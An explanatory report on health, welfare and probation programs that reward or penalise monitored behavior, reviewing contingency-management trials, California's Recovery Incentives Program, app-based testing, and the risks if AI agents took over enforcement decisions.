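# Risks of AI systems that reward or punish people for monitored behavior

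## What are these systems, and how do they work?

Clinics, welfare agencies and courts run programs that check whether a person has done something and then pay, withhold money or punish according to the result. The behavior might be staying off a drug, attending an appointment or being home by a set hour. Verified behavior is behavior that a test, device, record or official has checked, rather than behavior that the person only reports. Health programs mostly use rewards. Welfare agencies mostly use conditionality, which makes a benefit depend on behavior such as job search. Probation services rely on sanctions, which are losses that follow a recorded failure. Officials and ordinary software run these programs today, but some legal scholars expect AI agents to take over some of the decisions. AI agents are systems built on language models that pursue a goal over many steps and can act through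 other software.

In contingency management, clinicians reward a patient each time the patient shows objective evidence of a target behavior. *California Pays Meth Users To Get Sober*, a KFF Health News article, describes one patient, Quinn Coburn, who has used methamphetamine for most of his adult life. Coburn gives urine samples at a counseling center in Grass Valley, California. Each sample free of stimulants earns him a gift card, worth $10 per test in the first week, $11.50 in the second and eventually $26.50. By mid-May 2024 he had completed 20 weeks and made $521.50. A patient who fails a test gets no money that day but can come back and try again.

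Guides to Social Policy Law's *Suspensions, demerits & reconnection*, a handbook for Australian officials, gives the invented example of Jenny, a job seeker. She misses an appointment with her employment services provider, the contractor that supervises her job search. Her payment stops and a demerit goes on her record. Several days later she tells the provider that she slept in. The provider doesn't accept this as a valid reason and rebooks the appointment, and Jenny gets no money until she attends. People in her position normally receive back pay once they attend. If they fail to reconnect within four weeks of the notice, the payment ends.

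A probationer in Cook County, Illinois, who is under a court-ordered curfew wears a radio tag on one ankle. The curfew typically runs for 12 hours a day, and a receiver in the home picks up the tag's signal. If the probationer is not home when the curfew starts, the receiver detects no signal and generates an alert, which staff investigate. The officer may then file a non-compliance report, and the court may impose a sanction, according to the Cook County Adult Probation Department's *Adult Probation Electronic Monitoring Program*. Lawyers call this a technical violation because it breaks a supervision rule but is not a new crime.

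### The six steps

Different as they look, the three programs run through the same sequence.

| Step | Patient, California | Job seeker, Australia | Probationer, Cook County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the rule | No stimulants in the urine | Attend the appointment | Be home during curfew |
| Monitor | Urine sample once or twice a week | Attendance record | Ankle tag, by radio or GPS |
| Verify | Drug test on the spot | Provider asks why the person was absent | Staff investigate the alert |
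| Decide | A published schedule sets the amount | Provider judges whether the reason is valid | Officer decides whether to report, then the judge rules |
| Pay or penalize | Gift card | Suspended payment and a demerit | Court sanction |
| Hear a challenge | A fresh test at the next visit | Provider first, then a national phone line | Court hearing |

The people who write the rule choose what to ignore. California's program counts only stimulants, so a patient whose sample contains opioids but no stimulants still gets the gift card.

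A system that monitors behavior collects a signal, but it also needs to verify that the signal means what it appears to mean. *How paying people to quit smoking can work* (The BASIS, 2026) reviews a pilot trial by Dian Gu and colleagues that paid 83 homeless smokers to quit. Participants reported whether they had abstained for the past seven days, and a carbon monoxide reading then confirmed or contradicted the report. An ankle tag provides weaker evidence, because a missing signal can mean either that the wearer is out or that the device has failed. The digital rights group EFF warns in *Electronic monitoring* that GPS tags can lose their connection, which can trigger an alarm or even lead to an arrest warrant.

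Cook County treats an alert as notice of a "potential violation". But Virginia Department of Corrections' *Electronic Technology Supervision Programs* (2024) describes an alert from the vendor's system as notice of a "detected violation", which implies that the breach is established before an officer has looked. An alert is a false flag if it records a failure by someone who complied, for example by being at home, or who had a valid excuse.

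The order of the steps also varies. In Australia the demerit goes on the record first, and an official confirms it only after speaking to the job seeker. Since October 2024 job seekers have had five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage before their payment stops. Ben, another invented job seeker in the handbook, had a car crash on the way to a compulsory activity. He contacted his provider within the five days, and the provider removed the demerit and did not stop his payment. If he had spent that week in hospital without a phone, he could have lost his payment under the same rule.

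A challenge is most useful when it can test the monitoring itself. In a 2003 case cited in *Correa v. State*, a later American ruling, an Indiana appeals court reversed the revocation of a juvenile's probation for curfew violations. The state could not establish that the monitoring equipment was reliable, and the juvenile's mother had already told a probation officer that it seemed to be malfunctioning.

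### A fixed rule, a risk score or an AI agent

Any of the six steps can be automated, but automating the decision changes a program the most. For example, a probationer might get home 20 minutes late because a bus broke down.

A fixed-rule system is software that applies written rules the same way each time and learns nothing from data. If curfew begins at 7:00 and a person's tag comes into range at 7:20, the software logs a violation. A late bus makes no difference unless a rule covers it. If the rules call for a hearing after three violations, the third one brings a hearing. California's payments for negative drug tests also follow fixed rules, and clinic staff don't negotiate the amounts. *The path forward for substance use disorder treatment using contingency management* (Kaufman, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) describes the schedule. For the first 12 weeks, each week of negative tests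 raises the payment by $1.50. A positive test or an unexcused absence resets the next payment to $10, and two negative tests in a row restore the earlier rate.

Rules of this kind fail when the law requires judgment. A 2022 amendment in Australia allowed officials to consider a person's circumstances before canceling payments, and to reduce the penalty or waive it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that automatic cancellations continued anyway.

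A risk score is a numerical estimate, based on past cases, of how likely a person is to break a rule or be in error. A human then acts on it. The officer handling the late return might see the alert beside a score calculated from earlier arrests and missed appointments, and might report someone with a high score but settle the matter by phone with someone whose score is low. The score summarizes what happened to other people with similar records and contains no information about the bus. The officer has to ask about that, so the value of having a person make the decision depends a good deal on whether that person has time to ask.

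An AI agent with discretion could message the probationer to ask what happened, check the bus company's service notices, read the case file, and then drop the matter or send a report to the court. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) suggests that governments may in time let such agents decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. This is a forecast about public administration in general, not a description of any existing benefit or probation program. Such an agent can respond to circumstances that no rule-writer foresaw, but its decisions are less predictable. No written rule fixes the outcome, so two people on the same broken-down bus could be treated differently.

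Working programs combine these arrangements. Cook County's tags follow a fixed rule up to the alert, and people decide everything after it.

### Reinforcement and punishment

Psychologists use both words more narrowly than everyday speech does. Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behavior before it more frequent, and punishment is a consequence that makes it less frequent. The effect settles the label, whatever anyone intended. Either can work by adding something or by taking something away. Coburn's gift card adds something welcome after a clean test, which makes it positive reinforcement if clean tests become more common. A night in jail adds something unwelcome. Stopping Jenny's payment takes something away after a missed appointment, and restoring it when she attends is negative reinforcement, because attending puts an end to something unpleasant. It follows that a sanction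 which leaves conduct unchanged is not punishment in this sense at all. It is only a loss. Speed is part of the theory as well: Kaufman and colleagues describe contingency management as providing "immediate, monetary reinforcers". Hawaii is now looking at both immediate rewards and immediate penalties for methamphetamine use, as Hill (2026) reported in *Can Hawaiʻi Kick Meth With Gift Cards And 2-Day Jail Stays?*

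### Withholding a reward and removing an income

A $50 bonus for attending and a $50 deduction for not attending are the same incentive on paper, because both leave a person who attends $50 ahead of one who doesn't. But the starting point differs, and this shows most clearly when the system makes a mistake. Someone wrongly denied the bonus still has the income they had before the program, while someone wrongly given the deduction has $50 less than they were counting on to pay the rent. That may be a nuisance for a person with savings, but a person without them is likely to have needed the $50 for food at the end of the fortnight.

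People on benefits usually have little money to spare. The Commonwealth Ombudsman put Australia's main unemployment payment at between A$715.10 and A$836.50 a fortnight, with a few exceptions, and cited an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult. The Ombudsman said that cancelling payments can be "catastrophic". Before cancellations resumed in October 2026, welfare groups warned of people being left without money for food or rent, as The Point reported in *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

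The sanctions in use are also larger than the rewards. By a rough estimate from California's schedule, one false positive late in the first 12 weeks would cost a patient about $60, counting the reset. An Australian job seeker who reaches the third penalty for persistent failures loses the payment and must wait four weeks to return to it, losing about A$1,430 even at the lowest rate.

The difference between a bonus and an income is not always clear. Coburn planned to give his whole $599, the most a patient can earn in a year, to the foster parents who were housing him, so a withheld reward would have left his household with less money. The reset is also a small penalty within a reward program. Conversely, many Australian suspensions only delay payment because recipients get back pay, although a landlord may not accept late rent.

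Time spent in jail cannot be given back. Khyla Mason, a 21-year-old awaiting trial in St. Louis, went back to jail for a month after her ankle monitor recorded more than two dozen violations, News From The States reported. Mason said some of them were trips to buy food or diapers, or to take her two-year-old son to the hospital.

### What older evidence can tell us about AI agents

Most of the evidence predates AI agents and concerns officials, judges, clinic staff and fixed-rule software. It is still relevant to agents because the six steps remain when an agent takes over the decision. An agent that ruled on curfew breaches would rely on the same tags, which would still lose signal. If an agent stopped a benefit in error, the recipient's rent would still go unpaid.

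Findings that depended on the habits of human enforcers apply less well to AI systems. An overstretched probation officer, for example, overlooks some late returns. Kolt observes that limits on human attention and administrative capacity have always kept enforcement partial, and that AI agents working at much greater speed and scale could remove those limits. A rule that did tolerable harm when officials enforced it a third of the time might do much more harm if an agent enforced it every time.

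### The case for such systems

Consistency is the most familiar argument for these systems. Under a fixed schedule, a patient the counselor finds difficult earns the same as the counselor's favorite, and people can cite a written rule when an official treats them worse than a neighbor. But the value of consistency depends on the rule. DEWR, the Australian employment department, described its compliance framework as "fair, working as intended" in a report covering late 2020. The Ombudsman later identified unlawful cancellations after the 2022 amendment, affecting 964 job seekers. The process had treated them all alike, without considering anyone's circumstances.

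Speed and cost matter too. Under California's program, patients learn their test result and receive the reward in the same visit, which is hard to arrange when an official has to approve each payment. Cook County used to check curfews by phone and random home visits. It began replacing those checks with tags in 2012, and its Adult Probation Department cites accountability, efficiency and public safety as the reasons. A tag monitors the person throughout the curfew instead of only at the moment of a call or visit.

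A stronger argument, which applies mainly to rewards, is that for many stimulant users the realistic alternative to a gift card program is no treatment. American regulators have approved no medication for stimulant use disorder, and Kaufman and colleagues report that only about one in four Americans who needed treatment for substance use in 2022 received any. California had enrolled about 2,700 patients by May 2024, and the California Department of Health Care Services' *Recovery Incentives Program* now lists 24 approved counties. John Duff, who directs the program at Coburn's counseling center, told KFF Health News that the price had made it "a hard sell", but he changed his mind because patients kept coming.

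## Do rewards for verified behavior work?

Patients who keep coming back for gift cards may be those who would have stayed off stimulants anyway. Since the early 1990s, researchers have measured the reward's effect by randomly assigning patients to treatment with or without it. In these trials, clinic staff ran the tests and payments followed a written schedule. No learning system made any decisions, so the results are evidence about rewards, and only indirectly about an AI agent that might give them out.

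### How a schedule works

California's schedule has a typical structure, but its amounts are not typical. A urine test can detect stimulants for roughly two to four days after use, so for the first 12 weeks patients give samples twice a week, at least 48 hours apart. Some drug use would go undetected if the gap were longer, and a single lapse could count twice if it were shorter. A coordinator reads the result on the spot and enters it into a fixed-rule system called Incentive Manager, which calculates the payment and issues the gift card. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Washington State University wrote the manual for this program, which the California Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) runs. They explain that payment is immediate because people new to abstinence are used to the instant reward of the drug. The first goal is deliberately easy, since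 patients earn the first $10 after a few days without stimulants.

With a rise of $1.50 for each clean week, someone who passes all 24 tests in this phase earns $438. The manual's own example is a patient who fails the second test of week 5:

| Visit | Result | Payment | Payment without the lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 5, first | Negative | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| Week 5, second | Positive | $0 | $16.00 |
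| Week 6, first | Negative | $10.00 | $17.50 |
| Week 6, second | Negative | $17.50 | $17.50 |

The lapse costs this patient $23.50, including $7.50 from the reset. The designers restored the full rate after two clean tests so that a patient who lapsed would have a reason to stop again within days. One failed test can cost at most $43, at the first visit of week 12, which is less than the rough estimate of $60 given earlier.

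Staff can excuse a missed visit if the patient brings documents, but a third excused visit in a row still triggers the reset. A patient who spent two weeks of the first phase in hospital would come back to a $10 payment. From week 13, patients take one test a week, for $15 at first, then $10, and $21 for the last. These payments add up to $161 and bring the total to $599.

Nancy Petry, a psychologist at the University of Connecticut, developed a cheaper version in which patients who test clean draw from a bowl of 500 slips. Half the slips carry only praise, 209 win a prize worth about $1, 40 win about $20, and one wins about $100. The average draw is worth a little over $2. The number of draws rises with each consecutive clean test and resets after a failure. The US Veterans Health Administration adopted a prize bowl in 2011, according to Filter's *California to Offer Contingency Management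 for Stimulant Use on Medicaid*.

Cheaper rewards seem to work at least as well as more expensive ones. *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction* (Ainscough, McNeill and colleagues, 2017) describes a Connecticut trial with 76 methadone patients who used cocaine. Those who could win up to $300 in prizes stayed off cocaine for significantly longer than patients in standard care, while those who could earn up to $585 in vouchers did not. With groups that small, the difference between prizes and vouchers may well be due to chance.

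### What the trials found

Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994), in *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, gave 40 adults in Vermont the same counseling and offered half of them vouchers for clean drug tests. In the voucher group, 75% completed 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others. Participants' longest periods of abstinence averaged about 12 weeks in the voucher group and about six in the other group.

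Vouchers did little to keep methadone patients in Baltimore off cocaine unless the patients had to earn them by passing drug tests. Kenneth Silverman and colleagues reported this in *Sustained Cocaine Abstinence in Methadone Maintenance Patients Through Voucher-Based Reinforcement Therapy* (1996). Each of the 37 patients could receive up to $1,155 in vouchers over 12 weeks. About half had to earn theirs with clean samples, and the rest received vouchers in the same pattern whatever their tests showed. Nearly half of those who had to earn the vouchers went at least seven weeks without cocaine, while only one patient in the comparison group went more than two.

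Larger trials had less dramatic results. *Effect of Prize-Based Incentives on Outcomes in Stimulant Abusers in Outpatient Psychosocial Treatment Programs* (Petry, Peirce and colleagues, 2005) reports the biggest test of prize draws, which enrolled 415 stimulant users at eight community clinics. After 12 weeks, 49% of the prize group were still in treatment, compared with 35% of those in usual care. The odds of staying abstinent for the full 12 weeks were 4.5 times as high with prizes. But the share of submitted samples that tested positive was low in both groups and hardly differed between them. Patients in the prize group had longer records of abstinence largely because they stayed in treatment and kept giving clean samples. Nobody knows whether the patients who left were using drugs, so the estimated size of the benefit depends on what one assumes about them.

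*Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (Bolívar, Klemperer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 74 randomized trials with 10,444 adults who were taking methadone or a similar medicine. It measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For abstinence from stimulants, *d* was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92), which means that about 76% of the rewarded patients did better than the average patient in the comparison group. Results varied considerably between trials, but 18 of the 22 stimulant trials found a significant benefit. When a program required abstinence from several drugs at once, the effect was smaller, with a *d* of 0.46.

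For illicit opioids, Bolívar and colleagues estimated an effect of *d* = 0.58, whereas Ainscough and colleagues had found no evidence of an effect four years earlier. Ainscough and colleagues had only two opioid trials to pool, and the two conflicted. In a Los Angeles trial of 202 patients, prize draws made no difference, while in a Baltimore trial of 120, vouchers significantly lengthened abstinence. Many other studies lacked the figures the reviewers needed, and when the reviewers requested data for 35 studies, they received it for six. The two reviews therefore disagree less than they seem to. Bolívar and colleagues found 11 opioid trials and could use nine in their estimate. Their estimate deserves more weight, but four of the 11 trials found no benefit, so the case for opioids is weaker than the case for stimulants.

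The quality of the trials is another reason for some caution. Ainscough and colleagues rated only two of their 22 trials as strong evidence, and 13 of the 22 took place in Maryland. Bolívar and colleagues rated about half of theirs as strong, but their ratings left out whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. That was sensible, since patients can't be kept from knowing whether they are being paid, but some of the effect could come from the attention and encouragement around the payment.

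Larger rewards went with larger effects in that analysis. *Data-Driven Contingency Management Incentive Magnitudes*, a review in *JAMA Psychiatry* by Carla Rash and colleagues (2025), found that the median reward in studies with a medium or large effect was $128 a week, adjusted for inflation. *Drug Medi-Cal Organized Delivery System Interim Evaluation Report*, the official evaluation of California's program by Urada, Antonini and colleagues (2025), calculates that this comes to $1,536 over 12 weeks. California pays at most $438 over the same period. Some smaller rewards have worked, but California can't assume it will get similar effects when it pays less than a third of the median.

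### After the payments stop

Only seven of the 74 trials that Bolívar and colleagues reviewed had usable results from after the rewards ended, and their combined effect was close to zero (*d* = 0.02). Results from individual cocaine trials are mostly similar. Four weeks after the vouchers stopped, Silverman's patients were no longer doing significantly better than the comparison group. In a later Baltimore trial with 59 patients, the benefit remained at eight weeks, but in one with 193 patients, it had gone by 12 months.

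A broader review, *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment* (Ginley, Pfund and colleagues, 2021), was more hopeful. It pooled 23 randomized trials, in which patients were typically tested about 24 weeks after treatment. The odds of abstinence were 1.22 times as high for patients who had received rewards. If 30 of every 100 patients in the comparison groups were abstinent, about 34 of every 100 in the reward groups would be. The confidence interval began at 1.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. The manual for California's program describes the effect to clinic staff as "lasting", which overstates this evidence.

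Rewards can be worth giving even if their effect fades once they end. Blood pressure pills also stop working when people stop taking them, and doctors still prescribe them. Months without methamphetamine are valuable if they keep a person alive. *Contingency Management for Stimulant Use Disorder and Association With Mortality* (Coughlin et al., 2025) compared 1,481 US veterans who had received contingency management with 1,481 similar veterans who had not. Those who had received it were 41% less likely to die within a year.

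A lower death rate would be a remarkable result for prize draws, and the rewards may not explain it, because the veterans were not randomly assigned to receive them. The researchers matched the two groups on their medical records, but those records don't show who is willing to come in twice a week for a urine test. People who are willing probably differ in other ways that help keep them alive. The finding doesn't establish whether the rewards prevented any deaths, but it is a good reason to run a randomized trial large enough to find out.

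### California's clean tests

In California's program, 95.5% of the drug tests that clients took were free of stimulants. Urada and colleagues calculated this headline figure from 5,010 clients who had joined early enough to finish all 24 weeks. These clients gave 103,704 clean samples and 4,884 positive ones. The figure leaves out the 30,485 tests they missed without an excuse. The evaluation also gives two stricter figures, one that counts unexcused absences as failures and one that divides the number of clean samples by all the tests clients could have taken, including those due after they had left.

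| Clients | Number | Clean, of tests submitted | Clean, if unexcused absences are failures | Clean, of all possible tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with time to finish | 5,010 | 95.5% | 74.8% | 52.6% |
| Used stimulants in the month before joining | 695 | 87.0% | 59.1% | 34.3% |
| Came from residential treatment | 727 | 99.5% | 83.3% | 63.5% |
| Already in outpatient treatment | 573 | 98.2% | 77.8% | 54.4% |

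Urada and colleagues think it too harsh to count every absence as drug use, because early survey answers suggest that clients usually miss tests because of scheduling conflicts. That is plausible for people who were still enrolled, but less so for everyone who dropped out in the first month, as about a fifth of the recent users did. The veterans' program's figures have a similar gap. In a 2018 study that Filter cites, over 91% of its tests were negative, but patients attended somewhat more than half of their scheduled sessions.

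The results for recent users matter most because these users had the most to change. Urada and colleagues point out that the recent users' 87.0% is close to the 85.3% average in published trials. When all possible tests are counted, though, California's recent users had a rate of 34.3%, compared with an average of 47.7% in the trials. The comparison is rough, since the trials included some patients who had already stopped, but it suggests that the program helps active users less than the research programs did. The smaller reward might explain the gap, as might the difference between a research clinic and an ordinary one.

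The evaluation had no control group, so it can't separate these explanations or show what the gift cards achieved. In a 2024 survey, 69% of clients in their first two weeks said they had not used stimulants in the past 30 days, so many had stopped before they joined. The evaluation also reports that 63.9% of clients with a discharge record left treatment successfully, compared with 39.7% of outpatients with stimulant problems before the program began. But so many of the program's clients had recently left residential care that the group would probably have done better than the earlier outpatients even without gift cards. The evaluators work at UCLA, which also trains the clinics. Because counties joined at different times, they could have run a better test by comparing changes in early and late counties, as they did for the state's wider reform of drug treatment.

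More than 11,000 people had taken part in the program by the end of 2025, but it needs federal approval to continue. Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, pays for it under an authority that expires on December 31, 2026. The state asked for five more years on May 12, 2026, according to DHCS's *Section 1115 Waivers*. DHCS's *CalAIM Renewal Flyer* (2026) gives the last quarter of the year as the target for approval and January 2027 as the start. The state also wants to let counties outside its main drug treatment system join, according to DHCS's *CalAIM Section 1115 Application*.

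The application presents the evidence favorably. It correctly describes the 95.5% as a share of submitted tests, but omits both of the stricter figures. It also reports that 92% of participants credited the program with a good effect on their use of emergency rooms and hospitals. The revised evaluation gives 80%, counting only the 333 clients who answered that question.

### Where rewards have done little

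Employers have tried rewards on a much larger scale, with poor results. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) describes an experiment that randomly offered a wellness program to some of nearly 5,000 University of Illinois employees. The university paid people for completing a health screening and for joining activities such as exercise classes. Larger payments brought more people to the screening, but after a year the researchers found no significant effect on medical spending, health behavior or productivity.

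The same trial shows how results from programs without a control group can mislead. Employees who joined already had lower medical bills than those who did not, so simply comparing the two groups would have suggested that the program saved money. California's volunteers and the veterans in the mortality study could differ from other patients in the same way.

*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) studied BJ's Wholesale Club, an American chain of stores with about 33,000 employees at 160 sites. Twenty sites, chosen at random, offered health lessons with modest rewards for completing them. After 18 months, workers at those sites were about eight percentage points more likely to report regular exercise than workers elsewhere in the company. But their blood pressure, cholesterol and weight, as measured by nurses, were no better,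 and neither were their medical costs or their attendance in payroll records.

Both employers paid mainly for taking part. A drug clinic that pays for abstinence rewards the outcome it wants. McKay (2021), in *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder*, describes a trial that rewarded attendance instead, giving cocaine patients $10 gift coupons for follow-up sessions, most of them by telephone. The coupons almost doubled the number of sessions attended, but these patients' drug and alcohol outcomes were slightly worse than those of patients who got the same sessions without coupons.

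The HeartStrong trial rewarded people daily for something close to the desired behavior, so its failure to show a clear benefit is harder to blame on the design of the rewards. Volpp, Troxel and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Electronic Reminders, Financial Incentives, and Social Support on Outcomes After Myocardial Infarction*, enrolled 1,509 people who had recently had a heart attack. Two thirds received electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. Each day, if they were recorded as having taken their pills the day before, they had a one in five chance of winning $5 and a one in 100 chance of winning $50. After a year, they were as likely as the others to have died or returned to hospital with a vascular problem. They had filled enough prescriptions to cover 46% of days, compared with 42% for people in usual care, a difference that could be due to chance.

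Rewards have improved pill-taking elsewhere. In nine trials with patients in opioid treatment, Bolívar and colleagues found an effect size (*d*) of 0.75 for taking medication, mostly naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. Those programs offered an average maximum of about $10 a day. The HeartStrong lottery was worth $1.50 a day on average, even to someone who never missed a pill. The smaller reward probably explains part of the difference in results. It may also matter that many people take their pills after a heart attack without payment, so a lottery has fewer people to persuade.

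### Is it bribery?

The California manual's list of common questions begins with "You pay people to stop using drugs?" The manual answers that stimulants take over the brain's reward system, and that small payments give people a reward to weigh against the drug while they recover. Unlike a bribe, the payment doesn't seem to corrupt anyone. A patient who takes a gift card for a clean test gives up nothing that anyone else had a right to, whereas a bribed official sells a decision that belongs to the public.

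The safeguards only partly address the worry about what people buy. Shops will not accept the cards for alcohol, tobacco or cannabis, and according to the manual, a client who trades a card for stimulants will fail the next test. But only stimulant results affect the rewards, so a client could sell a card, buy fentanyl and still earn the next reward. Staff would have to discuss the risk of overdose with the client and offer an assessment for treatment.

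Another objection is that rewards are unfair, since people who never used drugs get no gift cards. Trials can't settle that, but they can show what the public gets for its money. No medicine is approved for stimulant addiction, so paying a few hundred dollars for some months of abstinence seems reasonable even if the effect fades. Clients also mention needs that are hard to begrudge. One told Urada and colleagues about using the rewards to buy food and clothes instead of stealing them.

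### Does pay crowd out a person's own motives?

The more serious objection, from psychology, is that people who start to see abstinence as something they do for pay may lose their own reasons for it and end up worse off when the pay stops. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 experiments, many of them with puzzles or games. People who had received an expected reward for the task tended to spend less of their free time on it afterwards.

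Penalties can have a similar effect. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centers in Israel, six of which began fining parents who picked up their children late. Lateness rose at those six, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time. It stayed high after the centers dropped the fine.

Few people enjoy quitting drugs the way they enjoy a puzzle, so there is less enjoyment for a reward to spoil. If the objection were right, rewarded patients would also do worse after payments end than patients who were never rewarded, but the trials so far don't show this. The follow-up estimate from Bolívar and colleagues is almost exactly zero, and the one from Ginley and colleagues slightly favors rewards. The Bolívar estimate is based on seven trials and has a confidence interval of -0.16 to 0.21, so a small harm remains possible.

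An average could also hide harm to some patients. Those who could be harmed most are people who had already stopped using drugs for their own reasons before anyone offered to pay them, and California has enrolled many of them. UCLA's current survey follows clients to week 28, four weeks after the last gift card.

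## What changes when an app or device checks the behavior in health care?

To earn a reward for a clean test in California, patients have to go to a clinic, twice a week at first. Phone apps let them take the test at home or at work. In the studies below, software timed the tests or calculated the payments by fixed rules. People made nearly all the judgments, and no app had discretion over who deserved a reward.

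### One test, step by step

*Digitally delivered contingency management during methadone treatment* (Alexander, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial planned for 240 people in Baltimore who use cocaine and are starting methadone, a medicine for opioid addiction. Half get an app from DynamiCare Health. Each patient chooses 12 hours of the day when a test may come. About twice a week, at a random time in those hours, the app sends a prompt, and the patient has four hours to respond. Patients film themselves swabbing their mouths so a viewer can check who is taking the test and whether they are doing it properly. They then photograph the result close up.

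A trained DynamiCare employee reviews the video and photo and decides whether the test is valid. The software then calculates the reward and loads it onto a prepaid debit card. The kit detects 16 substances, but only cocaine and opioids other than the patient's treatment medication affect the payment. After each consistent run of clean tests, the reward per test rises and the tests become less frequent, so a patient who stays clean keeps earning about $10.50 a week.

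Apps for smokers automate more of this, because a breath monitor can send its reading straight to the phone. *An mHealth Intervention With Financial Incentives to Promote Smoking Cessation* (Alexander, Businelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial with 60 Black adults in Oklahoma. While the smoker blows into the monitor, the phone takes two photos at random moments, and Microsoft's face recognition software compares them with a reference picture. The researchers tell participants to be consistent about wearing hats, glasses and ponytails. A mismatch pauses the payment until a staff member has looked at the photos and clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Face recognition is the only part of either system trained on data, and it can delay a payment but not refuse it.

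| Step | Saliva test, Baltimore | Breath test, Oklahoma |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Software, at random times | Software, twice a day |
| Sample | Patient, on video | Smoker, into a monitor linked to the phone |
| Identity | Employee watches the video | Face recognition, with staff settling mismatches |
| Result | Employee checks a photo of the test | Monitor measures carbon monoxide |
| Payment | Software loads the card once staff approve | Fixed schedule, with the card loaded weekly |
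| Missed test | No penalty, and another test comes later | No reward that day, and a return to the lowest rate |

The last row matters most to anyone with an unreliable phone. If the battery dies, the Baltimore patient misses one chance to earn, while the Oklahoma smoker also loses the higher rate built up over several weeks.

Remote payment isn't always fast either. The Oklahoma smokers wait up to a week for their money, although under the theory behind these programs, the reward should be immediate. An app described in *A Financial Incentives Program to Promote Smoking Cessation Among Recently Hospitalized Individuals* put the reward in a digital wallet right after each breath test, but users couldn't spend it until the end of 30 days.

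The debit cards also differ from cash in limiting where patients can spend the money. Baltimore's card does not work at liquor stores, and a version that DynamiCare supplied in Ohio also blocked bars and cash withdrawals. The blocks on merchants apply to types of business rather than products, so patients can still buy beer at the many American supermarkets that sell it. Some patients in a methamphetamine program found the limits too tight, while others approved of them. None of the studies here compared restricted with unrestricted cards, so the case for the restriction rests more on public acceptability than on evidence that it prevents drug use.

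### Do rewards still work at a distance?

The most recent randomized trial rewarded attendance rather than clean drug tests. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* (Hodgins, Yi and colleagues, 2026) followed 88 people who were starting outpatient treatment in Alberta, Canada. Everyone met a member of the research staff each week, nearly always on Zoom. In the reward group, people who had attended treatment could draw slips from an animated prize bowl on a website. The reward group stayed in treatment for an average of 62 days, compared with 30 in the other group, and went to more than twice as many sessions. Their prizes averaged only $59 each.

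That is a large effect for very little money, but a staff member, not a device, checked each person's attendance in the clinic's records. Hodgins and colleagues had also planned to compare remote rewards with in-person ones, but dropped the comparison because of the pandemic. The trial shows that a program can hand out rewards over the internet, but not whether a phone verifies behavior as well as a clinic does.

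The extra sessions also did not clearly reduce substance use. By the third month, people in the reward group reported no use on 67% of days and the others on 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. The study could have missed a modest benefit, because the researchers recruited fewer than half of the 118 people they wanted in each group, and only 46 of the 88 participants came to the final visit. Nobody tested the participants' reports, either. Still, the $10 coupons that McKay described also brought cocaine patients to more sessions without reducing their drug use.

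The best randomized evidence on tests taken at home comes from smokers. *Evaluation of the MoMba Live Long Remote Smoking Detection System* summarizes an earlier trial in which people sent videos of their breath tests over the internet. One group earned money only for abstinence, and the other received money whether or not they smoked. Paying only for abstinence worked better, as it had with Silverman's cocaine patients. The odds of a negative sample were 4.56 times as high in the group that had to earn the money (95% confidence interval 2.10 to 9.52).

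Monitoring seems to change behavior much less without a reward. *Current approaches using remote monitoring technology in alcohol use disorder (AUD)*, a 2025 review, reports a study in which 86% of people whose rewards depended on their breathalyzer results were abstinent, compared with 44% of those whose rewards did not. Two other systems gave patients breathalyzers to support outpatient care, and in randomized trials the breathalyzers alone did not improve on usual care. In a trial with a wearable alcohol sensor, rewarded participants had more alcohol-free days at first, but the gain had disappeared by follow-up.

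### Studies without random assignment

*Digital Contingency Management for Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (Zhang and Hardcastle, 2025) reports a 12-month study at four treatment sites around Cincinnati. Intake staff offered the app to every other patient. It used GPS to confirm that patients had come to their appointments, while the clinics did the urine tests as usual. App users attended 69% of their appointments, and their urine tests were clean 92% of the time. Patients in the comparison group attended 50% of theirs, and their tests were clean 85% of the time.

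The attendance result is much weaker than it looks. These figures cover 125 patients matched on sex, race, relationship status and insurance. In the full sample of 193, attendance was 65% with the app and 62% without it. Matching removed 60 of the 119 comparison patients, and judging by the averages, those 60 had attended about 74% of their appointments, more than the app users did. Over half of the original comparison group had no relationship status on file, so the matching may have sorted patients partly by how complete their records were. The difference in urine tests is more believable because it was about the same before and after matching. But everyone in the app group had agreed to take part, while the comparison group included people who might have refused.

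*Smartphone App–Based Contingency Management and Opioid Use Disorder Treatment Outcomes* (Marino, Karns-Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared 300 Texas patients on opioid medication who chose to use a reward app with 300 who did not. App users stayed in treatment for an average of 290 days in the first year, compared with 236 for the others, and 62% stayed the full year, compared with 39%. The researchers matched the groups only on age, sex, race and ethnicity, so, as with the veterans in the mortality study, the people who took up the rewards may have been more motivated to recover from the start. Only about one in six patients in the Texas network used the app, and anyone who left in the first few days had little time to sign up.

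The Texas app is also weak evidence about remote testing. It paid patients up to $800 a year for meeting goals they chose, such as taking their medication or going for a walk, rather than for drug tests. If the app did help, the encouragement and online support meetings might have helped as much as the money.

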